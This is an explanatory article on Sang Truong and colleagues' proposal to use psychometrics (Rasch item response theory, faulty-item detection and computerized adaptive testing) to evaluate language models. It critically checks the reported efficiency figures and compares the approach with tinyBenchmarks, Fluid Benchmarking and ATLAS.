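# Sang Truong's case for psychometrics and adaptive testing in AI capability assessment

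## Why Truong says average benchmark scores mislead

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers give an AI system to measure what it can do. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school arithmetic problems, and AIR-Bench consists of prompts that test whether a model handles harmful requests safely. The result is usually reported as an average score, the share of items the model got right. Developers quote this score when they release a model, and public leaderboards rank models by it.

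Sang Truong is a doctoral student in Sanmi Koyejo's Trustworthy AI Research lab at Stanford University, according to Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*. Nearly all of Truong's work on benchmarks is joint, with Koyejo, Yuheng Tu and various computer scientists and education researchers. They argue that an average score mixes up a model's ability with the difficulty of the questions it happened to get, and that nobody checks the questions. They propose fixing this with methods from psychometrics, the century-old science of measuring human abilities with tests. 林 (2026), in *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂*, a report for a Taiwanese news outlet, relayed Truong's point that a model's rank directly affects its market value and drives the decisions of developers and investors.

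### How a score depends on the items

Average benchmark scores are computed from a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item, where a cell holds 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues built one covering 183 language models and 78,712 items from 22 datasets in HELM, Stanford's public evaluation project. Many of its cells are empty because few models were tested on every item. For example, 91 models were tested on the medical exam questions of MedQA, but only 41 on AIR-Bench. A model's average score is the mean of the filled cells in its row, so if two rows have gaps in different places, their averages come from different sets of items.

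Scoring by averages belongs to classical test theory, which goes back to work by Francis Edgeworth in 1888 and Charles Spearman in 1904. In its standard form, an observed score is the sum of a true score and random error. The true score is the average a test taker would get over many repetitions of the same test, so it depends on which test is used. If the items are made harder, the true score falls even though the test taker's ability hasn't changed.

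Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that separate the two. Each test taker has an ability, written θ, each item has a difficulty, written z, and both sit on one scale. Truong and colleagues mostly use the simplest member of the family, the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

p = σ(θ − z), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

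A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is about 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and about 38% if it is half a unit below.

Suppose model A has ability 1 and the weaker model B has ability 0. A takes a test whose items all have difficulty 1.5, and B takes one whose items all have difficulty −1. A's expected score is σ(−0.5), about 38%, and B's is σ(1), about 73%. Anyone who reads only the averages will conclude that B is far better. If the models had swapped tests, A's expected score would have been about 88% and B's about 18%.

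If the difficulties are known, the abilities are easy to recover from the scores. The natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is −0.5 for A and 1 for B. Adding each test's difficulty gives −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 for A and 1 − 1 = 0 for B, the abilities we started with. If the items in a test vary in difficulty, the abilities must be estimated iteratively, but the principle is the same.

Truong and colleagues give two cases in which evaluators compare models on different items. Hospitals that test language models on their own patient records cannot share those records for privacy reasons, so models tested at different hospitals have faced different questions. In AI security, an evaluator who tries to make a model misbehave adjusts the prompts to that model. A more resistant model therefore faces harder attacks, and two models can have similar attack success rates even though one is much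 safer. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which Truong co-wrote, similarly argues that in tests in languages other than English, a single jailbreak success rate combines several causes of failure and hides which one is responsible.

To put the two hospitals' items on one scale, someone must first estimate how difficult they are. This usually means running the same reference models on both sets or finding some other link between them. The Rasch formula does not supply that link by itself. Truong and colleagues also report no experiment with hospital records, so their statement that an IRT score carries over from one hospital to another is an inference from other datasets.

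Truong, Tu and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this criticism. Their blog post *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, which shares the paper's title, compares Rasch ability with the average score on Civil Comments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments. When the models took the same items, the correlation was 0.99 and the two rankings were identical.

This is no accident of the dataset. Under the Rasch model with known difficulties, the best-fitting ability is the value of θ at which the expected number of correct answers equals the observed number:

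Σ σ(θ − z) = number of correct answers

The left side rises with θ, so on the same set of items, a model with more correct answers always gets a higher ability estimate, regardless of which items it got right. A leaderboard on which every model takes the whole benchmark would therefore have the same order whether it used averages or Rasch abilities. The advantage of ability estimates is that they allow comparison across different sets of items, which matters because full benchmarks are expensive to run and many evaluators use only a part.

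In their online textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2026) also argue more broadly that readers can learn little from average accuracy about why a system succeeds or where it fails. That is true, but a single Rasch ability has the same defect, since it also reduces a whole row of the response matrix to one number. The extra information in the Rasch model is in the item difficulties.

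### Two experiments with subsets

In one of two tests of their claim, Truong and colleagues picked a model at random and drew two separate random sets of 50 items from a bank with previously estimated difficulties. They scored the model on one set, once by its average and once by its Rasch ability, and used each score to predict which items in the other set the model would answer correctly. They did this 100 times, using ten models and ten pairs of sets for each.

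They compared the methods by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, the AUC is the probability that a method predicts a higher chance of success on a randomly chosen item the model answered correctly than on one it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Perfect sorting gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. On average, the AUC was 0.78 for the Rasch score and 0.50 for the average score. They conclude that the average score is highly sensitive to the subset drawn, whereas the Rasch score generalizes.

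That conclusion does not follow from these numbers. An average score gives every item the same predicted chance. If a model got 60% on the first set, the prediction for each item in the second set is 60%, every comparison is a tie, and the AUC within that model is 0.5 by construction. It would be 0.5 even if the average had been estimated from a million items without any error. (The paper reports a spread of 0.07 around this 0.5. A constant prediction cannot produce any spread within one model, and the description of the experiment does not account for it.)

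The AUC of 0.78 has a similar problem. For a single model, the Rasch prediction σ(θ − z) ranks the items from easiest to hardest whatever the value of θ, so a badly wrong ability estimate would produce the same AUC. The experiment does show that difficulties learned from other models predict fairly well which items a given model will fail, but it doesn't test whether the ability estimate is stable from one subset to the next. In another comparison in the paper, the authors likewise found that much of the predictive power came from item difficulty and not from the test takers' abilities, which they attributed to having many more items than models in their data.

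Random subsets are a mild test of average scores because they introduce chance error but no bias. An average over 50 randomly drawn items has a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points, so two models scored on separate random sets of 50 could easily differ by 10 points through chance alone. Koyejo describes this problem in Stanford University's *Evaluating AI language models just got more effective and efficient*: "Some models may do better or worse just by luck of the draw." Knowing the items' difficulties corrects for luck in which items were drawn, but not for luck in how the model answered them, which shrinks only with more items.

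The experiment with easy and hard subsets is much more relevant. For each dataset, Truong and colleagues estimated the item difficulties with one target model left out, then scored that model on 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 items each. They converted the average scores to the same logarithmic scale as the abilities so that the two could be compared. The reference value was the target's score on the full dataset, where the two methods largely agreed.

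On the three datasets with plotted results (a commonsense test, the text-classification collection RAFT, and AIR-Bench), the average scores fell into two separate clumps, one for the easy subsets and one for the hard. Neither clump contained the reference value, but the distribution of Rasch estimates did.

The averages were expected to differ, since the researchers had sorted the items by difficulty. The correction could have failed, because it required difficulties learned from other models to hold for a model that had played no part in estimating them. The results are evidence for both Truong's criticism of average scores and the proposed correction, but the test was lenient. The researchers count a method as reliable if its range of estimates includes the reference value, so a method with wide, noisy estimates could pass. They use one target model per dataset and don't report the average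 size of the error. The subsets are also more lopsided than most that an evaluator would meet in practice, although an attacker who tunes prompts to the model could well produce something similar.

### Faulty items

A mark of 1 often doesn't mean a right answer, though everything so far has assumed that it does. When it doesn't, the average is wrong even if all models take the same test. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried to find items with this problem using only the response matrix.

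Truong argues that anyone who reports only a total or average score treats that number as if it held all the information in the answers about the model's ability. Statisticians call such a number a sufficient statistic. If the total is sufficient, and if answers to different items are independent once ability is fixed, then it can be proved that there is a single underlying ability and that the Rasch model describes the answers. Under that model, the chance of success on every item rises with ability. Any two items should therefore correlate positively, or at worst not at all, and each item should correlate positively with the total, so an item that breaks this pattern is worth checking.

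A question with a wrong answer key shows how an average score can mislead. Strong models solve the problem but get a zero because their answers don't match the key, while some weaker models happen to give the answer in the key. Models that get credit for that question therefore tend to score lower on the others.

The authors use three statistics to catch this:

- The average tetrachoric correlation of an item with all the others. A tetrachoric correlation treats each right-or-wrong answer as the visible side of a continuous trait and estimates how strongly two such traits go together.
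- The item scalability coefficient, which adds up an item's covariances with the other items and compares the sum with what chance would produce.
- The item-total correlation, the ordinary correlation between the marks on one item and the models' total scores.

A low or negative value is only a reason to send the item to a human reviewer. The authors show mathematically that sound items can also score badly if a benchmark draws on several distinct skills, because a model may be strong in one and weak in another.

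The researchers applied the method to nine benchmarks, took the 50 most suspicious items in each by tetrachoric correlation, and gave most of them to specialists: two licensed medical professionals for the medical questions, a native speaker for a Thai exam, and one of AIR-Bench's creators for that benchmark. Across the nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged items (42 of 50) had real flaws. This figure covers only the most suspicious items, so it doesn't measure how common flaws are in a benchmark as a whole. The method also needs many different models. Precision on GSM8K rose as the researchers added more models from more developers, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. AIR-Bench and the Thai exam had about 40 models each.

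Many of the faults are simple mistakes. In one GSM8K problem, four girls raise $750, $430, $700 and $300 for a carnival. The total is $2,180, but the answer key gives $2,280. An econometrics question in MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, refers to "question 21", which isn't shown to the model. In the Thai exam, a scanning error changed a seven to a three, which removed the correct answer from the options. Another GSM8K problem has a correct answer key, but the automatic grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

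How many GSM8K items are bad depends on whether such grading failures count. Truong and colleagues put the share at about 5% in their introduction. In their experiment, they label 88 of 997 items (8.8%) invalid, using annotations that Joshua Vendrow and colleagues published earlier in 2025. Those annotations cover only ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. Their own expert then found 16 more invalid items. When they checked the first 100 items and included grading failures, roughly 30 were invalid, about 28 of them because of the grader. Those 28 questions can stay in the benchmark if the grader is fixed.

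Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) write in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that removing the faulty 8.8% of GSM8K items moves the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. They cite *Fantastic Bugs*, which reports the change of rank in one sentence of its introduction, next to the 5% figure, without a table of scores or a list of the models ranked. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* also credits psychometric diagnostics with flagging the 8.8%, but *Fantastic Bugs* took the 88 labels from the earlier human annotation and used them as the standard for judging its diagnostics.

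The roadmap prints a ranking of 11 models, although the GSM8K data in *Fantastic Bugs* cover 90. DeepSeek-R1's score rises from 80.9% to 94.6% in that ranking, while none of the other ten scores changes by as much as two points. Removing 88 of the 997 items cannot produce that rise. A score of 80.9% on 997 items is about 807 correct answers. Even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed all 88 removed items, it would have 807 correct out of 909, or 88.8%. To reach 94.6%, it would need about 860 correct answers, some 50 more than it had at the start.

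Regrading could explain the jump. If DeepSeek-R1 tended to write its answers in a form that the grader rejected, a better grader would mark many more of them correct, and the model might well move up several places. But the roadmap describes a different correction, and neither paper gives the scores needed to check this explanation. Readers can check the individual faults, since Truong and colleagues have published the full list of invalid questions.

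## How calibrated difficulty and adaptive testing would replace them

Benchmarks on the scale of HELM contain hundreds of thousands of items, and a language model can take hours, days or even weeks to answer them all. Grading the answers can take people hundreds of hours, or cost thousands of dollars if a strong language model does it. Truong and colleagues argue that this time and expense make frequent testing impractical for developers who want to check each new version and for anyone who monitors models after release.

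Many evaluators run only a random subset of a benchmark's items. This wastes items, because a strong model passes nearly all the easy ones and those results reveal little about its ability. Computerized adaptive testing, long used in exams for people, picks each item based on the current estimate of the test taker's ability. The evaluator first has to calibrate the items to learn how difficult they are.

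### Calibration

Calibration estimates each item's difficulty from the answers of many earlier models. Truong and colleagues used their matrix of 183 models and 78,712 items. They dropped any item that every model passed or every model failed, because the Rasch model can't give it a finite difficulty. If all models pass an item, for example, a lower difficulty always fits the answers better.

At the start, neither the abilities nor the difficulties are known. The usual method, the expectation-maximization algorithm, assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and begins with a guess at the difficulties. It works out how plausible each ability is for each model, given that model's answers. Then it shifts the difficulty of each item until the expected number of models that pass it equals the observed number:

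Σ E[σ(θ − z)] = number of models that passed the item

The sum runs over the models, and E averages over the plausible abilities of each. The new difficulties change which abilities are plausible, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning*, a chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook, explains that the mean ability must be fixed at 0 because adding the same constant to all abilities and difficulties would leave every prediction unchanged. An ability of 0 therefore means only that a model is average among those in the calibration sample.

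Calibration takes a lot of data. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ReEval* page, 37% of the cells in the released response matrix are filled, with more than five million graded answers that HELM had already collected. For a new benchmark, someone would first have to run dozens of models on all the items, and adaptive testing would save money only on models tested later. The item bank also needs new items as old ones become contaminated.

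### Choosing the next item

Fisher information measures how much an answer to an item narrows the estimate of ability. For a Rasch item it is p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. It is highest at p = 50%, where it equals 0.25. An item that the model passes 95% of the time carries 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and so does one that it passes 5% of the time. One well-matched item therefore gives about as much information as five that are far too easy or far too hard.

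Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Eighty items matched to the model's ability provide 20 units of information and a standard error of 0.22, whereas eighty items that the model passes 95% of the time provide 3.8 units and a standard error of 0.51.

To run the test, the evaluator starts with a guess at the model's ability, computes p(1 − p) for every unused item, and gives the model the item with the highest value. After grading the answer, the evaluator re-estimates the model's ability from all the answers so far and repeats the selection until the estimate is reliable enough or the budget runs out.

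Suppose the starting guess is 0 and the model passes an item of difficulty 0. Maximum likelihood, the updating method that Truong and colleagues mention, gives no finite estimate yet, because infinite ability best fits a single correct answer. *Learning* describes the standard fix of assuming in advance that abilities follow a normal distribution around 0. With a standard deviation of 1, the estimate after the first answer is about 0.40. The evaluator then looks for an item of difficulty 0.40, and if the model fails it, the estimate drops to about 0.07. Later answers move the estimate less and less.

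In a long adaptive test, strong and weak models both pass about half of their items if the bank has enough items at their level. The average score then contains almost no information about ability, so the evaluator has to rely on the difficulty of the items.

HELM now includes a version of this procedure. In its documentation, Truong and colleagues describe picking the item whose difficulty is closest to the estimated ability, which under the Rasch model is also the item with the highest Fisher information. The user sets a maximum number of items (50 in the example) rather than a target reliability.

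Truong and colleagues also tried two more complex IRT models. The two-parameter model multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by the item's discrimination d, so that p = σ(d(θ − z)). The three-parameter model adds a chance g of guessing correctly, so that p = g + (1 − g)σ(d(θ − z)). Neither outperformed the simpler Rasch model, which they kept. They think they had too few test takers to estimate the extra parameters well, which is plausible with only 40 to 91 models per dataset.

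Choosing the Rasch model has drawbacks. An AI model that guesses among four options will be right 25% of the time, but the Rasch model puts its chance on a very hard item near zero. The Rasch model also assumes that all items distinguish equally well between stronger and weaker test-takers. In the two-parameter model, an item's information is d²p(1 − p), so an item with a discrimination (d) of 2 can provide up to 1 unit of information, four times the Rasch maximum. A Rasch-based test can't select items for their higher discrimination.

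### Predicting difficulty and writing new items

Ordinarily, an evaluator calibrates a new item by having many models answer it. Truong and colleagues propose amortized calibration, which predicts an item's difficulty from its text. A language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, turns the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula turns those into a difficulty. They fit the formula to the response matrix so that the predicted difficulties explain the recorded answers as well as possible. Once the formula is fitted, calibrating a new item takes very little computation.

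The predicted difficulties gave results close to those from ordinary difficulties on two measures. The first was the correlation between the estimated abilities and the average scores on the full dataset. Even poor predictions would pass this test, since Rasch abilities and average scores rank models alike on the same items. The second measure, the AUC for predicting individual answers, is better evidence because it drops if the formula confuses hard items with easy ones.

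Adaptive testing also needs items at every level of difficulty. If a model has an ability of 2.5 and the hardest item left in the bank has a difficulty of 0.5, that item provides only about 0.10 units of information. Truong and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write items of a requested difficulty. They first trained it on existing items labeled with their predicted difficulties, then used reinforcement learning to reward items whose predicted difficulty was close to the request. For each request, the model writes 64 candidates, and the researchers keep the one whose predicted difficulty is closest.

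The average gap between the requested and predicted difficulty was 0.12 on the training set and 0.15 on the test set, about a tenth of the gap without the reward and selection steps. But the same predictor supplied the reward, selected among the 64 candidates and measured the error. The gap between the requested difficulty and the real difficulty, estimated from models' answers, could be much larger, and the paper doesn't report it.

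The researchers tested generated items on 35 real models. Two generators, one built on Llama and one on Mistral, each wrote 1,000 items in the style of AIR-Bench, and the models answered these along with the original items. For the eight models kept out of calibration, abilities estimated from the generated items correlated at about 0.81 with abilities estimated from the originals. That is encouraging, but with only eight models the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.25 to 0.96.

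Truong and colleagues call human experts "essential" for reviewing generated items and reducing bias. Their slides for a talk include an example that supports this, a generated MMLU item about how the rate of a chemical reaction depends on temperature. Options B and C are identical, and both are correct.

### Savings in simulation and in one real trial

The main efficiency result comes from a simulation. Truong and colleagues created 200 artificial test takers, drew their abilities from a standard normal distribution, and assigned each at random to adaptive testing or random item selection, with a budget of 400 items. They then counted how many items each method needed to reach a reliability of 95%. Their formula amounts to

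R = 1 − (average of 1/I) / (variance of the estimated abilities)

where I is the total Fisher information from one test taker's items. Since 1/I is the squared standard error, the fraction is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from measurement error.

Across the 22 datasets, adaptive testing needed 50% fewer items than random selection on average and 82% fewer at best, according to the version published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In the March 2025 preprint, Truong and colleagues reported reductions of 53% on average and 86% at best, using 172 models and 217,268 items.

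Artificial test takers of this kind behave exactly as the Rasch model predicts. The experiment therefore measures how much adaptive selection saves if the Rasch model and the item difficulties are correct. Real language models can fail items that should be easy for them under the Rasch model, in which case the saving could be smaller.

In the one trial with a real model, described in their blog post, Truong and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, which was not used in calibration, on Civil Comments. They treated the ability estimated from all the items as the true value and tracked the squared error over the first 200 items. Adaptive selection had a clearly lower error than random selection, but they do not give a percentage reduction in the number of items needed. Civil Comments has 29,407 items and is by far the largest of the 22 banks, so a well-matched item was probably easier to find there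 than elsewhere.

The paper reports that adaptive testing reaches 95% reliability on AIR-Bench after 31 of 4,985 items, but this doesn't fit the paper's formula. Each Rasch item carries at most 0.25 units of information, so 31 items carry at most 7.75, and the squared standard error is at least 1/7.75, or about 0.129. If the true abilities have a variance of 1, the estimates have a variance of at least 1.129, and the reliability is at most 1 − 0.129/1.129, or about 0.89. Reaching 95% would take at least 76 items, even if every item's difficulty exactly matched the ability of the model being tested.

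For 31 items to be enough, the estimated abilities would need a variance of about 2.6, far more than chance would produce in a sample from a standard normal distribution. The appendix does not explain this. The preprint also reports 31 items, but for a bank of a different size (5,236 items), while Truong's slides report 50, which by the same formula gives a reliability of at most 0.93. The comparison between adaptive and random selection may still hold, since both use the same formula, but an evaluator planning a test should not rely on the absolute item counts.

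Even if the figure of 31 items is correct, most of the 99.4% reduction from the full bank of 4,985 comes from accepting a less precise estimate, which a random subset allows too. Adaptive selection reduces the number of items needed by 50% on average and 82% at best, so a random subset would need about 62 items on average, and about 172 at most, to match the 95% reliability of 31 adaptive ones.

### Where the 99.9% comes from

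The textbook's last chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, makes the larger claim that 50 adaptively selected items can match the decision accuracy of "thousands", a reduction of 99.9%. It infers that most of the computing power now used for AI evaluation is wasted on uninformative items. But a 99.9% reduction to 50 items would mean starting with 50,000, not a few thousand.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studies the formulas that developers use to predict a model's performance from the computing power used to train it. The study used 6,612 checkpoints (saved stages of models in training) and 37,682 items from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The models ranged from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and each was trained on one of 25 mixtures of data. The task was to predict from the smaller models which mixtures would give the best results at 1 billion parameters.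 Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of mixtures that a method ranks correctly.

The researchers calibrated the items on five mixtures and tested the other 20 with 50 items *per benchmark*, or 500 of the 37,682 items in total, a reduction of 98.7%. The paper's abstract gives 99.9%, and one passage in the paper gives the count as 50 items out of 37,682, which would round to a 99.9% reduction. Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) also reports "as few as 50 questions" and a reduction of more than 99%.

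Neither percentage includes calibration, which required full evaluation of five of the 25 mixtures. The study as designed therefore used about 21% of the answers a complete evaluation would have required. The saving approaches 98.7% only if later studies reuse the same difficulties many times.

The preferred method, Beta-IRT, uses the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer instead of a mark of 0 or 1. In a simulation, it recovered Rasch difficulties from two test takers, while 0/1 marks required at least 64. But the simulated probabilities had random errors of only about 0.01.

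On real data, Beta-IRT matched the best traditional method on three benchmarks, including MMLU, and beat the alternatives on four. It found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to items that are too similar in difficulty, which limits what adaptive selection can do. The difficulties in BoolQ have a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.55 in ARC Challenge, a set of science questions.

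The study also found that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

θ ≈ a · log(compute) + b

Each tenfold increase in compute thus adds the same amount to a model's ability. If that amount were 1, the odds of a correct answer on every Rasch item would rise by a factor of about 2.7. With calibrated difficulties, the researchers can turn the predicted ability into a predicted score, even on items the model hasn't seen. For example, abilities estimated on ARC Easy predicted the scaling curve on ARC Challenge well. In their 2025 paper, Truong and colleagues had fitted such a line to 77 models with known training compute, and it predicted answers by unseen models to unseen items with an AUC of 0.82. Item difficulty may account for much of that result, as in the subset experiment.

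It is less clear how much of the saving comes from adaptive selection. An earlier version of *Item Response Scaling Laws*, submitted anonymously to the ICLR 2026 conference, compared adaptive testing with plain averages over 50 items from MMLU. When the researchers used probabilities, adaptive Beta-IRT was no more accurate or stable than the plain average. But with right-or-wrong marks and 100 items, adaptive testing made the estimates fluctuate about a third less from one checkpoint to the next. The published version reports no comparison with random subsets for its training experiments.

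It does have an equal-budget comparison for repeated sampling, where a model gets many attempts at each item and succeeds if at least one is correct. Using 12 models and 120 items, the researchers predicted success rates over up to 2,500 attempts from 50 attempts per item. The IRT method had a lower error than the traditional estimate for nearly all model-benchmark pairs. The researchers had first removed items that models almost never solved.

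In the earlier version, the researchers also tested whether difficulties carry over between setups. They compared difficulties from the HELM leaderboard, where models answer without random variation, with difficulties from repeated random sampling on the same items. The two sets agreed well on three of six benchmarks and poorly on the other three, so the researchers recalibrated the items for the new setup.

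## Other ways to shorten a benchmark, and what they estimate

Many evaluators only want to know what a model would have scored on the full benchmark. They need to estimate an average score rather than an ability, and IRT can help with that too. The use of IRT to evaluate language models was proposed before Truong's work. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2016 proposal by John Lalor and colleagues to measure language models by IRT abilities.

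### A fixed sample that stands in for the benchmark

Maia Polo and colleagues fit an IRT model to the recorded answers of earlier models, giving each item a difficulty and a set of weights for several abilities. A clustering algorithm then sorts the items into, say, 100 groups with similar difficulties and weights, and the researchers keep the item nearest the center of each group. A kept item whose group makes up 3% of the benchmark counts for 3% of the score.

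A new model answers only these 100 items. The researchers use its answers to estimate its abilities, then use those estimates to predict its chance of success on every item it didn't take. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, the new model gets 60 of its 100 right, and the IRT model predicts an average chance of 70% on the other 900. The IRT estimate of the full score is then (60 + 0.7 × 900) / 1,000 = 69%.

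If the IRT model fits badly, this estimate will be biased. The researchers therefore blend it with the weighted score on the items the model actually took:

estimate = λ · (weighted score) + (1 − λ) · (IRT estimate), where λ = b² / (v + b²)

Here b is the typical error of the IRT predictions on earlier models, and v is the sampling variance of the weighted score. The actual answers get more weight when the IRT model has been unreliable or the sample is large.

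With 100 items per dataset, the average error was about 2 percentage points on each of four benchmark collections. On MMLU, 100 of the roughly 14,000 items were enough to keep the error within about 4 points for 98 of 99 test models. By comparison, if a model's true score is 60%, a simple mean over 100 random items would be off by about 4 points on average, and reducing that error to 2 points would take about 380 random items.

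This method has advantages over an adaptive test. It produces a number that people already understand and that anyone can check by running the full benchmark. An evaluator can also run all the items at once, without waiting for each answer to be graded. Maia Polo and colleagues tried an adaptive version on MMLU that improved the estimates, but their implementation took over five minutes, whereas the ordinary IRT correction takes a few seconds. A disadvantage of the method is that a fixed public set of 100 items is easy to train on, deliberately or by accident.

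Truong and colleagues want something more general, an ability estimate that doesn't depend on which calibrated items the model took. In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, they describe their ICML paper as an extension of tinyBenchmarks and say the paper's method recovers benchmark accuracy within 2% from 1–18% of the items. That result doesn't appear in the main text of the ICML paper or of the preprint. The experiments there measure the reliability of ability estimates, their correlation with full average scores, and the AUC for individual answers, but not the error in a recovered average.

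The 2% figure also does not follow from the 95% reliability target. If abilities have a variance of 1, that target means a standard error of about 0.23 in ability, or nearly 6 percentage points in accuracy for a model that passes half of a set of equally difficult items. An evaluator who wants to estimate the full-benchmark average within 2 points therefore has direct evidence for tinyBenchmarks, but not for Truong's method.

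### Adaptive tests that use discrimination

Truong and colleagues tested adaptive selection mostly on simulated test takers, but Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested it on real language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted the two-parameter model separately for each of six benchmarks, using the answers of 102 language models from the public Open LLM Leaderboard. They then followed six other language models through pretraining, using 61 to 94 checkpoints from each.

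In Fluid Benchmarking, the evaluator sets the number of items in advance and always picks the unused item with the highest Fisher information. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that this rule favors items with high discrimination under the two-parameter model.

The researchers also tried IRT scoring on random items, which separates the effect of the scoring from the effect of the selection. These are the results with 100 items per benchmark (97 to 100 for tinyBenchmarks), where lower is better in both columns:

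| Method | Error in predicted rank | Fluctuation between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, average score | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 9.8 | 30.5 |

The first column shows how well results on one benchmark predicted a model's rank by accuracy on another benchmark for the same capability. The second shows the total size of the rises and falls in the training curve, divided by the curve's overall change.

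IRT scoring accounted for most of the improvement in ranking, and adaptive selection for most of the improvement in smoothness. With 10 adaptively selected items, the curves were about as smooth as with 500 random items scored by their average (10.7 against 10.2). tinyBenchmarks predicted ranks well, but its curves fluctuated more than those from plain random sampling.

With 500 items, the three methods had nearly the same ranking error: 9.1 for the average, 8.4 for IRT with random items and 8.3 for the adaptive test. Much of the benefit of IRT scoring in short tests therefore probably comes from correcting for luck in which items were drawn, and the Rasch model also corrects for this.

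Using discrimination to select items also helps avoid faulty ones, because a wrong answer key tends to give an item low discrimination. In tests of 100 MMLU items, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabeled items with random selection and 0.01 with their method. A Rasch test selects items only by difficulty, so Truong's team would have to remove faulty items beforehand.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, had far more data. Their method, ATLAS, uses the three-parameter model, calibrated on more than 3,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They first drop items that over 95% of models pass and items that barely correlate with the total score. During the test, they choose at random among the five most informative items, so the same few don't come up every time. The test stops once the standard error falls to a set threshold, with a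 minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

At the strictest threshold, 0.1, ATLAS used an average of 41 of about 5,600 items on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark. Its ability estimates differed from the full-bank estimates by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items and 0.198 for tinyBenchmarks. On WinoGrande, another commonsense benchmark, ATLAS improved less on random selection, with a difference of 0.155 using 70 items, compared with 0.167 for 100 random items.

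Those errors are too large for a standard error of 0.1, which would give an average error of about 0.08, half of what the researchers found on these two benchmarks. (On TruthfulQA, the average error was 0.064.) One possible reason is that a rule favoring high discrimination also favors items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance, which makes the test look more precise than it is.

When Li and colleagues converted abilities back into accuracy, using a formula from tinyBenchmarks, most of the advantage in error disappeared:

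| Benchmark | ATLAS: items | ATLAS: error in points | 100 random items: error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

ATLAS still saves 30 to 59 items per model. But someone who only wants the average and already has a calibrated bank could estimate it about as well by running 100 random items.

### What this means for the Rasch model

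A standard error of 0.1 requires 100 units of Fisher information. A Rasch item provides at most 0.25, so a Rasch test would need at least 400 items, the whole budget in Truong's simulation. To reach the same standard error with about 41 items, ATLAS needs around 2.4 units per item, which implies a discrimination above 3. Part of this gap comes from scale, because a Rasch model can account for uniformly high discrimination by spreading the abilities further apart, but it can't identify the most discriminating items.

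Truong and colleagues had few test takers. That is a good reason to keep the Rasch model for AIR-Bench, which had 41 models, but a weaker one for the datasets with 91. Hofmann and colleagues got good results from 102 models, using a statistical method that pulls uncertain discrimination estimates toward typical values, which helps when data are scarce. Even if a two-parameter model predicts answers no better than Rasch overall, it can still help select better items to ask.

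Neither Hofmann and colleagues nor Li and colleagues include an adaptive Rasch test in their main comparisons, so none of this measures how much worse the Rasch model performs in practice. Li and colleagues did compare the two-parameter model with the three-parameter one. The two-parameter model sometimes had slightly lower error in its ability estimates but often needed much longer tests.

The four methods differ as follows:

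| Method | Number reported | Choice of items | Models with recorded answers | Scoring model | Main test of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tinyBenchmarks | Estimated full-benchmark average | Fixed, about 100 per dataset | 395 for the Open LLM Leaderboard, 30 for HELM | IRT with several abilities, blended with a weighted average | Error in the average |
| Fluid Benchmarking | Ability | Adaptive, usually a set number | 102 | Two-parameter | Ranking on a related benchmark, smoothness of training curves |
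| ATLAS | Ability, convertible to accuracy | Adaptive, until a set precision | Over 3,000 | Three-parameter | Error against full-bank ability |
| Truong and colleagues | Ability | Adaptive, until a set reliability or number | 40 to 91 per dataset | Rasch | Items needed for 95% reliability |

### Ability and accuracy are different quantities

Li and colleagues describe two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande but received abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. They see this as an advantage because ability can distinguish models with the same accuracy. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what AI evaluations measure, think such differences can cause misunderstanding. They argue that evaluators should first say what they mean by capability. Accuracy is average performance on a set of questions, while IRT ability is an unobserved quantity defined by a statistical model, and a reader who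 confuses the two may draw the wrong conclusion.

The difference comes from discrimination. In the two-parameter model, the best-fitting ability solves

Σ d · σ(d(θ − z)) = sum of d over the items answered correctly

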